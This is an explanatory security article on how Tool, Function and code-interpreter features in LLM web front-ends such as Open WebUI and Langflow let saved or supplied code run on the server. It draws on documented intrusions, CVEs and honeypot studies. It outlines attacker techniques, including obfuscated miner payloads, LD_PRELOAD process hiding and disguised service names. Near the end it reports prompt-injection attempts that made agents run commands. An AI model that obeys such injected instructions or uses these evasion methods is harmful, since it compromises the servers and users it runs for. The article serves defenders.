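# How tool and extension features in LLM web interfaces can run attacker-supplied code on the server

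## What is a tool in an LLM web interface, and where does its code run?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people use one through a web page with a chat box. With ChatGPT, one company runs both the page and the model. Other people install the web application themselves and choose the model separately. For example, an organisation or a hobbyist can run Open WebUI (2026) on their own hardware and connect it to models on the same machine or at a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Here, *front-end* means the whole web application, including its server.

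On its own, a model can work only with its training data and the text of the conversation, so it cannot look up today's weather or query a company's sales database. A *tool* is a program or service that the front-end offers to the model for such tasks, with a name, a stated purpose and a list of parameters. Many front-ends let people write and save new tools in the browser, and in several of these products the web server then runs the saved code in its own process.

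Because of that last design choice, anyone who can save a tool can run any program they like on the server. The feature is meant to let users with permission do this. When an attacker does it, security researchers call it *remote code execution* (RCE), which means running code of one's own choice on someone else's machine over a network.

### The page, the server, the model and the tool

Somebody who types a question into a chat box sees one thing. Four pieces of software take part.

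The browser page displays the chat and sends what the user types to the front-end server. After login, the browser also holds a *session token*, a credential it attaches to each request to identify the user. Anyone who has the token can act as that user without knowing the password. The front-end server stores the accounts, chats, uploaded files and keys for paid access to model providers. The model may run on the same machine, but it often runs in a provider's data centre and receives only what the server sends it. The tool is a fourth program, and its code may run inside the server's own process or on a remote computer.

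Taking over the front-end server does not by itself compromise the model, and the attack may not require the model to do anything.

### One function call, step by step

*Function calling* is the exchange in which a model outputs a tool's name and arguments and the surrounding software runs the tool. A weather tool for Open WebUI could look like this:

```python
class Tools:
    def get_weather(self, location: str) -> str:
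        """
        Look up the current weather in a city.
        :param location: the city's name
        """
        return ask_weather_service(location)
```

Open WebUI's *Tools* explains that a Tool is a single Python file containing a class named `Tools`, whose methods the model can call. The software turns the type hints (the `str` after `location`) into a machine-readable description for the model. The last line, which carries out the tool's task, stays on the server.

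OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange into five steps. With the front-end server in the role of the developer's application, they go as follows:

1. The server sends the model the user's question about the weather in Paris, together with the tool's description: its name, its purpose, and the fact that it takes a location. The description takes up room in the model's prompt and costs money like any other input.
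2. The model outputs a short piece of structured text in place of an answer. It contains the name `get_weather`, the argument "Paris", and an identifier for matching the result to the call.
3. The server reads this text, finds the program with that name and runs it on "Paris". The program contacts a weather service and comes back with 25 degrees.
4. The server sends the model a second request, containing the earlier material plus the result.
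5. The model outputs a sentence for the user saying that it is 25°C in Paris. Or it outputs another tool call, and the server goes round again.

The tool's code runs only in step 3, and the model executes none of it. Open WebUI's *Server-Side Tool Calling over the API* describes what happens when a script, rather than a browser, sends the question. If the request identifies a chat and a message and asks for a streamed reply, the server runs the whole loop until the model stops calling tools. If the request leaves out the chat and the message, and does not select an older "legacy" mode that allows one round of tool calls, the server returns the model's tool call to the script without running it. The model's output can be identical in both cases, so whether it leads to any action depends on the software that receives it.

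The same guide says that Open WebUI runs tools with the user's "credentials and permissions". These are permissions inside the application, such as whether the user may search the web or generate images, not the operating system permissions that decide what a program may read and change on the machine. Open WebUI's *Security Policy* states that tool code runs with the same access as the backend, the server side of the application. Even a user with the least privileged account who asks about the weather therefore starts a program with all of the backend's access. This is harmless if the program does only what the example above does.

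Open WebUI's *Extensibility* recommends Tools for jobs that need a secret API key, because the key stays on the server and the model receives only the result. This hides the key from the model and the person chatting, but not from other code running in the same process.

### Hostile source, hostile arguments, hostile generated code

"A malicious tool call" can mean several quite different things, and they call for different defences.

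The most direct danger is the tool's source code. Suppose the person who wrote `get_weather` replaces its last line with code that copies the server's database. They don't need to trick the model or change the description it receives. Open WebUI's *CVE-2026-0766*, a page contesting a public vulnerability record, confirms that once a user with the right permission writes Python into a Tool and saves it, the server runs that code. The attacker must be able to save or change a tool, or persuade someone who can.

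Even a trustworthy tool can receive malicious arguments. The model produces the arguments from the conversation, which may include a web page or uploaded document written by a stranger. That text can contain a *prompt injection*, which is wording that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The risk to the weather tool is small, because a strange place name only gets a strange answer from the weather service. But if a careless tool pasted the place name into a command line, part of the "name" could run as a command. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injections and malicious inputs will reach their servers. Purdue RCAC's *MCP Integration*, a guide from Purdue University's research computing centre, warns users that a tool server may also return untrusted content, which then goes into the model's prompt.

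Hostile arguments to a tool whose code isn't malicious can do only what that code allows. That limit largely disappears with a *code interpreter*, a feature that runs programs the model writes. In Open WebUI's default mode, this feature is a tool called `execute_code`, and its argument is the Python program to run. An attacker who can steer the model through a poisoned document can in principle choose what runs, without an account on the front-end or permission to save anything. The usual defense is to run the generated code in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact.

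In Open WebUI, model-written code runs by default in a sandbox in the user's browser, while a Tool's code runs on the server without a sandbox.

### Where the code can run

| Place | Examples | Whose rights the code has | What data it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's browser | Pyodide, Open WebUI's default engine for model-written Python | Those of a web page, with further limits from the sandbox | Files attached to the chat; by default, not the browser's stored data for the Open WebUI site |
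| The front-end process | Open WebUI's Tools and Functions | Those of the server process | Every user's chats, provider keys, environment variables, any file or network address open to the server |
| A separate notebook server or container | Jupyter; Open Terminal | Those of the notebook server or container | Files there, including other users' files if people share it, and whatever its network connection allows |
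| A remote tool server | OpenAPI and MCP servers | Those of the tool server's own process | The arguments, any user details or credentials that the front-end forwards, and the tool server's own data |

Pyodide is a version of Python that runs inside a browser. Open WebUI's *Python Code Execution* says that Pyodide runs "at an opaque origin" by default, which means the browser treats the code as belonging to no website and keeps it away from the Open WebUI page's cookies and stored data. This isolation is guaranteed only while an option to keep Python files across page reloads is off. Administrators can also list Python modules that the interpreter should refuse to import, but the project warns that this is a convenience filter, not a security boundary.

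Open WebUI's engine setting can move the Run button from the first row of the table to the third. Every user has this button beside code that a model has written, whether or not they have permission to use the code interpreter. With Pyodide, the button runs the code on the user's computer. If an administrator has switched the engine to Jupyter, a server for running Python notebooks, the code runs there. Open WebUI starts a new Jupyter process for each run and deletes it afterwards, but this mainly clears the variables. Open WebUI's *Open Terminal* describes Jupyter as a shared environment that does not isolate users from one another.

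Open WebUI now labels both engines "legacy" and recommends Open Terminal, which gives the model a full command line. By default, that command line runs in a Docker container, a package with its own file system and a common form of sandbox. Whoever installs Open Terminal can also run it directly on the machine, without the container's limits. Some model providers sell a hosted version, so the code doesn't run on the front-end owner's hardware. According to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's containers have 1 GB of memory by default and expire after twenty idle minutes, and Anthropic runs a similar service.

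*In-process execution*, the second row, matters most for RCE. The extension and the web server run as one program, sharing memory and processor time. The Open WebUI documentation includes a warning that an ordinary blocking function in a Tool stalls every other user's request while it runs. According to the project, the extension and the server also have the same access.

A *tool server* is a separate program that offers tools over a network, though it may run in a container on the same machine as the front-end. Its code cannot directly read the front-end's memory, but the front-end can still send it sensitive data. For connections to OpenAPI servers, Open WebUI has a "Forward cookies" option, off by default, that sends the server every cookie the browser holds for the Open WebUI site, including the session cookie. Whoever runs the server could then act as each user who called it. The project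 advises never enabling the option for a third party's server.

### What people can add to Open WebUI, and who may add it

Open WebUI has three account roles. A *pending* user has no access until an administrator approves the account, an ordinary *user* has whatever permissions administrators grant, and an *administrator* controls the system. Which of them may install an extension (any code that someone adds to a front-end after installation) depends on the kind of extension.

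**Tools**, with a capital T, are the Python files described above. Administrators can create them, as can ordinary users with the `workspace.tools` permission, which is off by default. According to Open WebUI's *Permissions*, this permission appears in the administrators' menus as "Tools Access", and a further permission for importing Tools depends on it. The Security Policy equates granting `workspace.tools` with giving someone shell access, meaning a command line on the server.

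**Functions** change the interface itself, and only administrators may add them. The name is unfortunate, since Functions have nothing to do with function calling and some never involve a model. Open WebUI's *The Feature You're Waiting For Might Already Be a Plugin* (2026) sorts them into four types:

- A *pipe* adds an entry to the list of models. Behind the entry is custom code, which may contact another provider, query a database or switch on the lights.
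- A *filter* sits between user and model, and can rewrite or block messages in either direction. A hospital might use one to strip out patients' details.
- An *action* puts a button under a reply, for instance to export it as a PDF.
- An *event* runs when something happens on the server, such as a new user signing up. This type arrived with version 0.10.0, and some of the project's own introductory pages still list only the other three.

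All four run in the server process, like Tools. When an administrator saves a new Function for the first time, Open WebUI shows a warning that Functions allow arbitrary code execution and asks for confirmation.

Pipelines do similar work to pipes and filters but run on a separate server. Open WebUI's *Pipelines* recommends them for heavy computation and Functions for simpler needs. An older FAQ answer, *What's the difference between Functions and Pipelines?*, also recommended Pipelines because Functions could not install extra Python packages, but Functions now can. Pipelines, too, execute arbitrary code by design, and the Security Policy makes administrators responsible for controlling who creates them.

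One of the two kinds of **external tool server** is the OpenAPI server, which describes an ordinary web service in a standard format. Open WebUI turns each named operation into a tool. When an administrator adds a server for everyone, the Open WebUI server sends the requests. Ordinary users can add their own through Tether, a companion app that connects to the tool server from the user's computer and makes it visible only to that user. This route seems to be new, since in August 2026 the project still described a permission called "Direct Tool Servers", off by default, that let users add OpenAPI servers in their settings.

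The other kind uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to tool servers. Only administrators may add MCP servers. Open WebUI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* justifies this restriction on the grounds that an MCP server can hold long sessions and, over some types of connection, run commands on the host. Open WebUI does not support those types of connection, according to the same page, but the project considers the protocol privileged enough to keep the rule. This is slightly odd, because an administrator can let an ordinary user write Python that runs inside the server but cannot let the same user register an MCP server whose code runs somewhere else.

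On a fresh installation, both login and the plugin system are on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3639* lists the defaults as `WEBUI_AUTH=true` and `ENABLE_PLUGINS=true` in its public record of a bug that exposed Tools' source code to users who should only have been able to run them. The plugin system can therefore run Python on the server from the start, and the permission keeps ordinary users from using it to do so.

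Langflow is an open-source Python application in which people build LLM workflows in the browser by connecting boxes called components, whose code they can edit. Flowise is a similar visual builder, written mainly in TypeScript, whose boxes are called nodes. Flowise's *Open WebUI* describes a kind of pipe through which Flowise workflows can appear as models in Open WebUI.

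## How does a saved script come to run on the server?

In Open WebUI, a new Tool first runs when somebody clicks Save. The server runs the file before it stores the text in its database and before any model receives the tool's description, so the code runs even if no model ever calls the tool.

Open WebUI's source code is public, so anyone can check the order. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and small web applications, hosts copies of the file that handles saving and of the loader, the part of the server that turns a Tool's text into a running program. Both copies come from older releases. The loader recognises pipes, filters and actions but not events, which arrived in version 0.10.0, and Releasebot's *Open WebUI Release Notes* (2026) list version 0.13.0 as the newest at the start of November 2026. Some details have probably changed, but in its analysis of CVE-2026-0766,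 whose timeline runs to September 2026, Open WebUI still names the same loader and the same permission check before it.

### From the Save button to `exec()`

Suppose someone has written a Tool in the browser's editor and clicks Save. The browser sends the text to the server, which then does the following:

1. It checks the account. Administrators may go on, and so may ordinary users with the `workspace.tools` permission. Anyone else gets an error.
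2. It checks the tool's internal name, which may contain only letters, digits and underscores and must not belong to another Tool.
3. It updates old import lines. Four outdated phrases, such as `from utils`, become their modern equivalents by plain search and replace.
4. It reads the header, a block of text at the top of the file, for a list of Python packages that the Tool needs, and installs them.
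5. It passes the whole source text to `exec()`, a built-in Python function that runs a piece of text as a program inside the current process.
6. It looks for a class named `Tools` and creates an object from it.
7. It goes through the object's methods and generates the descriptions that models will later receive.
8. It inserts the Tool into the database. The table, in a further copy on Hugging Face, has separate columns for the source text, the descriptions and the Tool's settings.

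The code has to run this early because in step 7 the server gets the descriptions by inspecting a live object, which exists only after the file has run. Open WebUI could have done this differently, since Python can also parse a file without running it. Mintlify's *Manage tools*, an unofficial guide to Open WebUI's API, calls this stage "load and validate", which is a little misleading because the loader validates a file by running it.

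The loader also checks for a `Tools` class only after calling `exec()`. If the class is missing or the program crashes partway, the person saving it sees an error and the Tool never reaches the database, but any code that ran before the error has already taken effect. A clean list of Tools therefore doesn't prove to an administrator investigating a break-in that nobody ran code. The server logs failed loads, although code with the server's rights may be able to tamper with the log. The disk offers little evidence because the loader deletes its temporary copy of the source as soon as loading ends.

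When someone edits an existing Tool, the server loads the new text in the same way as when a Tool is first saved. It keeps the resulting object in memory and reuses it, but the next use of the Tool runs the file again if the server has restarted or if the text in the database no longer matches the text it loaded. Opening a Tool's settings can also load it, because the server needs the live class to determine which settings to show. The settings form can run further code, because a Tool's author may fill a drop-down menu from a method, which the server calls to get the choices.

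The loader for Functions is almost identical, but it looks for a class named `Pipe`, `Filter` or `Action` and switches off any Function that fails to load.

### Packages in the header

Step 4 can bring in code that nobody typed into the editor. A Tool's header may contain a `requirements:` line that lists package names. The server passes these names to pip, Python's standard package installer, which normally downloads packages from a public index.

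Open WebUI's *Development*, a guide to writing Tools, has an example header for a tool that reverses a string. The header's `requirements` line lists four packages for building LLM applications, none of which the tool needs. The line is presumably there to show the format, but anyone who copied the whole header into a Tool would install all four.

The server runs pip with its own copy of Python, so a new package becomes available to the server and to every other extension. Installing it can also replace a library version that the server depends on. Some packages run code while pip installs them, and that code would run before the Tool's first line. In Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Open WebUI PIP install_frontmatter_requirements Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), Peter Girnus and Brandon Niemczyk treated the installation step as a separate route to code execution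 and blamed it on unvalidated header text, though the advisory now includes the project's reply that this is intended functionality. The loader on Hugging Face passes the package names to pip as separate arguments, without a command shell, so a package name could not simply add a second shell command. An attacker would rarely need to add one, because whoever writes the header also chooses the package.

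The server skips the installation in offline mode or when administrators set `ENABLE_PIP_INSTALL_FRONTMATTER_REQUIREMENTS` to `False`. With the second option, they can build the packages they want into the server's image beforehand. Open WebUI's *Community Plugins* recommends this for deployments that run several copies of the server, because copies that install packages at the same time can interfere with each other. Neither setting affects step 5. A Tool without a `requirements` line can still use Python's standard library and every package already on the server.

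The loader file also contains a routine that installs together the packages for all active Functions and all Tools owned by administrators. It leaves out ordinary users' Tools. This apparent precaution achieves little, because the server installs an ordinary user's packages when that user saves the Tool.

### A tool with two print statements

The weather tool needs only small changes to show when each part of a file runs:

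```python
"""
title: Weather with two messages
"""

print("The file is loading")

class Tools:
    def get_weather(self, location: str) -> str:
        """
        Look up the current weather in a city.
        :param location: the city's name
        """
        print("Someone called the tool")
        return "25 degrees"
```

Both messages go to the server's output, where an administrator can read them, and not to the chat. The first `print` is at the *top level* of the file, outside any class or function, so Python runs it as soon as it reaches the line. The second is inside a method. When Python reaches a method definition, it creates the method without running the lines inside.

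| Event | "The file is loading" | "Someone called the tool" | Does a model take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user saves the new Tool | Printed | Not printed | No |
| A user misspells `Tools` and the save fails | Printed | Not printed | No |
| A user edits the Tool and saves it again | Printed again | Not printed | No |
| A user opens the Tool's settings | Printed if the Tool is not in memory | Not printed | No |
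| A model calls `get_weather` | Printed if the server has to load the file again | Printed at every call | Yes |

The last row does not show an oddity in the copies on Hugging Face, where the save routine keeps the loaded object but not the text that the server later compares it with. The first call after a save would therefore load the file a second time and print the first message again. The two copies may come from different releases, so the oddity could result only from reading them together.

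Tools can also have a method named `__init__`, which Python runs whenever it creates an object from the class. A `print` there would also run during loading, like the one at the top of the file, because step 6 creates the object.

The save routine runs the first `print` without contacting a model, so it would work the same way on an installation that has none connected. A model's safety training therefore gives no protection here. A filter that checks prompts for malicious instructions doesn't help either, because it inspects chat messages, and a Tool's source reaches the server through a different route.

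The second `print` runs only when a model calls the tool. That isn't much of a safeguard either, because even a well-behaved model decides whether to call it without seeing the code inside the method.

### What the code inherits

An operating system gives rights to a process as a whole, not to each piece of code inside it. `exec()` does not start a new process, so a Tool opens files with the same rights as Open WebUI.

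What the code can do depends first on the account the server runs under. According to *Open WebUI Agent Security Risks*, a profile of the product by the security company Adversa AI, the server runs as root in the default Docker container. Root is the Linux account that can read and change everything, so a Tool could rewrite Open WebUI's own program files. Root inside a container does not automatically control the computer underneath, because the container limits which files and devices the code can access unless the administrator has opened them up.

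The code also gets the server's *environment variables*, the named settings that a process receives when it starts. Open WebUI's *Reference* counts more than 200 of them and notes that they include secrets. For example, the project's installation instructions show how to pass in an OpenAI key as `OPENAI_API_KEY`. Any code in the process can read such a variable with one line, and whoever copies the key can use it elsewhere at the owner's expense.

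The other Tools may contain more keys. According to OSV's record of the bug that exposed source code, authors commonly write API keys, passwords and the addresses of internal services into their Tools. An author can keep a key out of the source by putting it in the Tool's settings, but those settings are stored in the same database.

That database also holds everyone's chats. It may be a SQLite file on the same machine or a PostgreSQL server on another. A Tool can reach it in either case, because the Tool runs inside Open WebUI, which needs a working connection to the database.

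Some legitimate extensions show how far this access goes. *Community Plugins* lists a Tool that writes descriptions of models into the database, and Open WebUI advises previewing the Tool's changes first. An event Function called User Disclaimer makes people accept terms before they can use the site. It keeps each account's role at *pending* until the person accepts, then restores the old role. A third extension redesigns the site and sends the new look to every connected user at once. Tools run with the same access as these Functions, so an ordinary user who is allowed to save Tools could write one that changes their own role to administrator.

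A Tool connects from the server's address, so it can reach whatever the server can reach, often including a second machine that runs the models. It may also reach internal services, which many organisations don't protect carefully because nobody outside can connect to them. If the administrator has given the container access to a graphics processor (GPU), an option in the installation instructions for running local models faster, the Tool can use that too.

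In the older code, deleting a malicious Tool removes its text from the database and its object from memory, but does not uninstall packages or stop a program that the Tool has already started. It also can't take back a key that someone has copied.

### Why scanning the source is a weak defence

The loader does not search submitted files for dangerous words, such as the names of modules that start other programs, or reject files that contain them. Its only rule about the text is the search and replace in step 3, which changes "from config" wherever the phrase occurs. A Tool that should print "Settings loaded from config" would print "Settings loaded from open_webui.config". This mistake is harmless, but a scanner that rejected files by matching words in the same way would reject good Tools because of their comments and messages.

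Failing to spot bad code is more serious. Python determines what names refer to while a program runs, and the program can construct names or generate more code as it runs, so the source doesn't have to contain the word the scanner searches for. The file doesn't have to contain all the code either, because packages listed in the header and anything the Tool downloads later are stored elsewhere. A longer list of forbidden words doesn't solve this. The difficulty reflects a general result in computer science that no program can reliably predict what every other program will do when it runs.

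Even if a scanner could recognise every network request and file access, blocking them would rule out most of the Tools that people want. The weather tool has to contact a weather service, and a Tool for a sales team has to log in to the customer database with a secret key. A malicious Tool may use the same operations and differ only in what it sends and to whom. *Community Plugins* asks administrators to read the code themselves, be wary of anything obfuscated, and consider whether, for example, a translation plugin has any reason to read the database. A person can judge this because they know what the plugin is supposed to do, and a scanner's list of words doesn't include that information.

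Open WebUI makes a more basic objection in its analysis of CVE-2026-0766. It writes that "there is nothing to validate in the submission", because the submission is the program that the user wants to run. That seems right for this feature. A server can treat everything entered in a comment form as text and never run it, but it can't apply that rule to a Tool editor, which exists to accept programs.

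A scanner can still help catch careless copies of known malware or decide which files a person should read first, but having one is not a good enough reason for an administrator to let strangers save Tools. Limiting what the code can reach when it runs, for example with a sandbox, doesn't depend on guessing the code's purpose from its text.

### Saving a tool amounts to shell access

This supports Open WebUI's comparison of `workspace.tools` to shell access. Under the project's security policy, the permission is intended to allow reading files, making network requests, reading environment variables and installing packages through the header, although outside researchers have disputed whether that resolves the issue.

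If anything, the comparison understates the access. A new user on a shared Linux machine normally gets a separate account that can't read other people's private files, and the system can identify which user's account each program runs under. Someone who writes a Tool gets the access of the server's account, which is root in the default container, and the operating system attributes everything the Tool does to Open WebUI.

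The rule also has to cover people who can edit a Tool but not create one, since saving an edit runs the new code, just as the first save does. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45395* (2026) records that before Open WebUI 0.9.5, a user with write access to a single Tool could replace its code and run it without having `workspace.tools`. The permission to import Tools deserves the same caution because Mintlify lists it as sufficient for creating a Tool, although according to the project's own documentation it depends on `workspace.tools`. Administrators who don't need any of these features can turn off the plugin system with `ENABLE_PLUGINS`.

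## What have attackers done with this feature?

In 2025 an attacker saved a malicious Tool on an Open WebUI server belonging to a customer of the security company Sysdig, and used it to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker did not need a stolen password or a bug in Open WebUI. Attacks on Langflow have mostly relied on bugs, several of which let strangers run code without logging in. Security companies have recorded many such attacks on decoy servers. The attackers in these reports mostly wanted computing power or secret keys.

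### The Open WebUI intrusion of 2025

Hernandez and Rizzo (2025), in *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload*, trace the intrusion to a "training system" that the customer had accidentally exposed to the internet. Somebody had presumably switched off the default login. The server required no login and gave every visitor administrator rights, so anyone who found it could save a Tool on it. The attacker probably did this with an automated script instead of the browser editor, and such a script can try thousands of other servers with almost no extra effort.

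The attacker made the Tool by adding malicious code to the end of a default template. As with any Tool, the code ran without a model having to call it. The attacker had also *obfuscated* the added code, or deliberately made it unreadable, by compressing and encoding it in 64 nested layers. Hernandez and Rizzo wrote a short program to unpack them. An administrator who opened the Tool would have seen an ordinary example followed by a block of unreadable text. The block gave no hint of what the code did, but legitimate Tools rarely need one, so its presence was reason enough to investigate.

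On Linux, the unpacked script copied itself into a hidden folder and downloaded two *cryptominers*, programs that earn cryptocurrency by doing calculations for the currency's network. XMRig mines Monero, usually on ordinary processors, and T-Rex mines coins such as Ravencoin on graphics cards. The attacker collects the coins, and the server's owner pays for the electricity and is left with a slower machine. The script also ran a `kill_miners` function every three seconds, presumably to keep other attackers' miners off the server.

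For each new victim, the script posted a message to a channel on the chat service Discord with the server's address, operating system and graphics card, and the account the script was running under. Hernandez and Rizzo call this "command and control", a term for the channel attackers use to send orders to infected machines, but the code they reproduce only sends messages out.

Much of the remaining effort went into hiding the miner. The script contained the source code of two small libraries, which it tried to compile on the victim's machine. One made common system utilities leave out any process named `systemd`, which is also the name of a standard part of Linux. The other erased the miner's command-line arguments to hide the wallet address and mining pool. Both relied on `LD_PRELOAD`, a Linux setting that loads a chosen library into a program before its usual ones.

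To survive a restart, the script created a *service*, a program that the operating system starts automatically and restarts if it stops. The attacker named it `ptorch_updater`, after PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library likely to be found on such a server. This step may have failed. One of the alerts that Hernandez and Rizzo list is for a compiler starting inside a container, and ordinary Docker containers don't run the part of Linux that manages services. If the script can't create the service, it continues without reporting an error.

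On Windows, the script also installed Java and used it to start programs that steal credentials from Chrome extensions and Discord. Hernandez and Rizzo call the Windows version "almost undetectable" because only one or two of the roughly 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning website, recognised each of the main files. That doesn't mean nobody could have noticed the program's behaviour. The post doesn't mention the Windows version running on any victim's machine. A server is an unlikely place to find passwords saved in a browser, so the attacker may have been targeting people who run Open WebUI on their own desktop.

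One of the two wallets held about $700. Hernandez and Rizzo could not determine the balance of the other, which was for Monero, a currency designed to keep balances private. The attacker may have made more or less than $700 from this server, since they may have already spent some of the money and some of it may have come from other victims.

The post's title calls the payload AI-generated, but the evidence is rather weak. Hernandez and Rizzo thought the code's style was typical of a language model, then gave parts of it to a ChatGPT code detector, which judged it "highly likely (~85–90%)" to be generated by AI or written with heavy AI assistance. They don't report how often the detector is right about code of known origin, so readers can't tell how reliable the percentage is. They also found that a human had written some of the code and count this in the detector's favour, but its verdict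 would fit almost any mixture of human and AI work. The attacker may well have used a model, but the defender has to remove the same miner either way.

### Langflow's public flows

The Open WebUI attacker used the Tool feature as designed, on a server that wrongly treated every visitor as an administrator. The Langflow attack that drew the most attention in early 2026 used a feature meant to be open to everyone.

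Langflow calls a saved workflow a *flow*. An owner can make a flow public, for example to offer a chat assistant to people who have no account. Before a flow can run, the server has to build it, which includes running the Python code in its components. The part of the server that built public flows had a bad flaw: a visitor could send a new version of the flow along with the request. The server then built the visitor's version, including any Python in it, without a sandbox. The flaw is known as CVE-2026-33017. (A CVE is a numbered public record of a software vulnerability.)

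Langflow had a similar problem a year earlier. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), versions before 1.3.0 had an endpoint (an address where the server accepts one kind of request) for validating code. Anyone could use it to run code without logging in. The developers fixed this by requiring a login.

Requiring a login would not have been a good fix for the newer flaw, because it would have shut out the people public flows are meant for. According to the project's advisory, quoted in Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, the endpoint is open by design, and the mistake is accepting flow data that contains code from a visitor. The server therefore has to build the flow that the owner saved and ignore any code the visitor sends. An administrator who checked only whether each endpoint required a login would have found the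 2025 flaw, but in 2026 the same check would have turned up an endpoint that had a good reason not to require one.

The Langflow project published its advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Within hours, Sysdig had put vulnerable servers online as *honeypots*, decoys that attract attackers and record what they do. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attempt to 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published a working exploit on GitHub by then, but the advisory named the endpoint and explained how code got in, which was enough for attackers to write their own.

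The attempts became more ambitious within a few hours:

- Four addresses sent the same harmless-looking test. It asked the server which account it was running under and sent the answer to an outside address, which told the sender that the attack worked. The requests even carried the name of Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. Sysdig found no public Nuclei template for this flaw, so somebody had probably written a private one.
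- Another address used a custom script to list folders, read the system's list of accounts and try to download a further program.
- By 20:55, less than five hours after the first test, an attacker was copying the server's environment variables. The same operation searched for databases and settings files and read the secrets in them.

Sysdig counted six source addresses in the first 48 hours, but there were probably fewer attackers. The four that sent an identical test likely belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so they may also have belonged to one operator, or to two who shared a toolkit.

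The server's response to the test showed that Langflow ran under an ordinary account called `langflow`, not as root. This limits what an intruder can change on the machine, but it didn't protect the keys in the environment variables.

Sysdig's post, whose title says that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", describes attacks on Sysdig's own decoys. The attackers ran a test at hour 20 and began stealing secrets about five hours later. Most organisations take much longer than that to install updates, with a median of about 20 days according to Sysdig.

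### Later flaws in Langflow

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have used. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, CISA added CVE-2026-33017 on 25 March, a week after the first attempts on the honeypots, and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it. By August, CISA had added four more Langflow flaws.

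| Flaw | Added to the catalogue | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | The endpoint for validating code runs code from people who have not logged in |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | The endpoint for building public flows runs code that a visitor sends |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | The server doesn't properly check which website a browser's request comes from |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | A user can get around access checks by supplying an identifier |
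| CVE-2026-0770 | 21 July 2026 | A person without an account can run code |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | A login bypass leads to administrator access and code execution |

The last of these is probably the most worrying because it affects default installations, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*. The vulnerability is in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 of Langflow, which IBM now owns.

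CISA's list is also incomplete. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity count twelve exploited Langflow flaws up to 11 August 2026, eleven of which joined the list that year. They work for VulnCheck, a security company that keeps its own catalogue. On 1 September, Arghire (2026) reported a thirteenth in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. This flaw, CVE-2026-0768, also lets strangers run Python without logging in.

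Not all of these flaws involve components or their code. CVE-2026-33497, for example, is a mistake in how the server delivers profile pictures. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) explains that an attacker can use it to read any file that Langflow can open, including the key that signs its login tokens. With that key, the attacker can presumably forge a login and run code through the ordinary component editor.

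IBM announced two more critical flaws on 28 October 2026, both exploitable without an account. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), only version 1.13.0 fixes them, and neither was in CISA's catalogue two days later. Their absence offers little reassurance, because CISA took a week to list CVE-2026-33017. A public module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, already uses one of the new flaws to list a server's tools without logging in, though it doesn't run code.

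### What intruders do when nobody stops them

Sysdig's account covers two days. VulnCheck left its Langflow decoys running for weeks, and Reiter and colleagues describe two intruders who settled in.

One attacker was after credentials. VulnCheck put its decoy online on 12 May 2026, with Langflow set to log in every visitor automatically, and the attacker had a working command line eight days later. Over the next ten days they installed proxy programs, a remote-administration tool and an hourly job to keep their access. On 30 May they ran a program that collected credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds. VulnCheck investigated on 8 June and found the machine connected to an outside chat server from which the attacker could control it. VulnCheck's catalogue dates the exploitation of this flaw, CVE-2026-5027, from 8 June, 19 days after the break-in.

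The other intruder wanted to mine cryptocurrency. They got in on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, more than a year after its publication, and did little for almost a month beyond leaving a marker file. They began mining on 29 May, switched off the system's audit log on 10 June, and used a newer Langflow flaw to plant another hidden program on 23 June. A day later they were scanning for other targets from inside the decoy, and then moved on to another machine.

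Both cases suggest that an administrator has some time to act after a break-in, though little of that time is useful once the keys are stolen. Changing the keys on 31 May would not have prevented the theft, but it would have stopped the stolen copies from working.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers a wider range of honeypots, including Langflow, Flowise, Open WebUI and LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests to several model providers. It lets people test an MCP server's configuration before saving it, and the vulnerable versions did this by running whatever command the configuration contained. Attackers submitted a fake server whose command downloaded a miner and then gave the correct MCP reply, so the test appeared to succeed. They also hid the output of their commands in the description of a made-up tool. The flaw is much like the way Open WebUI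 validates a Tool by running it.

Elsewhere in the study, Wiz reports attempts to use prompt injection to make agents in Open WebUI, Flowise and two other products run a command. The attacker can't see the agent's reply, so the command makes the server look up a web address that the attacker controls, and the lookup shows that the command ran. This kind of attack uses an existing tool instead of saving a new one. Wiz did not capture any of the prompts and reconstructed them from the processes that started and from published techniques, so prompt injection is a plausible but unproven explanation. Wiz doesn't say whether any attempt on Open WebUI succeeded, and the miner it describes was in a folder belonging to Node-RED, an automation program.

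On the Langflow honeypot, an attacker put a miner in a folder named `.claude`, the name Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses for its settings folder. Attackers now choose names like this and `ptorch_updater` because they look normal on a machine full of AI software.

### How common are these attacks?

The 2025 intrusion shows that somebody has used Open WebUI's Tools to take over a real organisation's server, but not how often this happens. Hernandez and Rizzo know about it because the victim was a customer of their company. A hobbyist whose computer is mining cryptocurrency for an attacker may notice only that the fan is loud, and a company that finds a malicious Tool has little reason to report it publicly.

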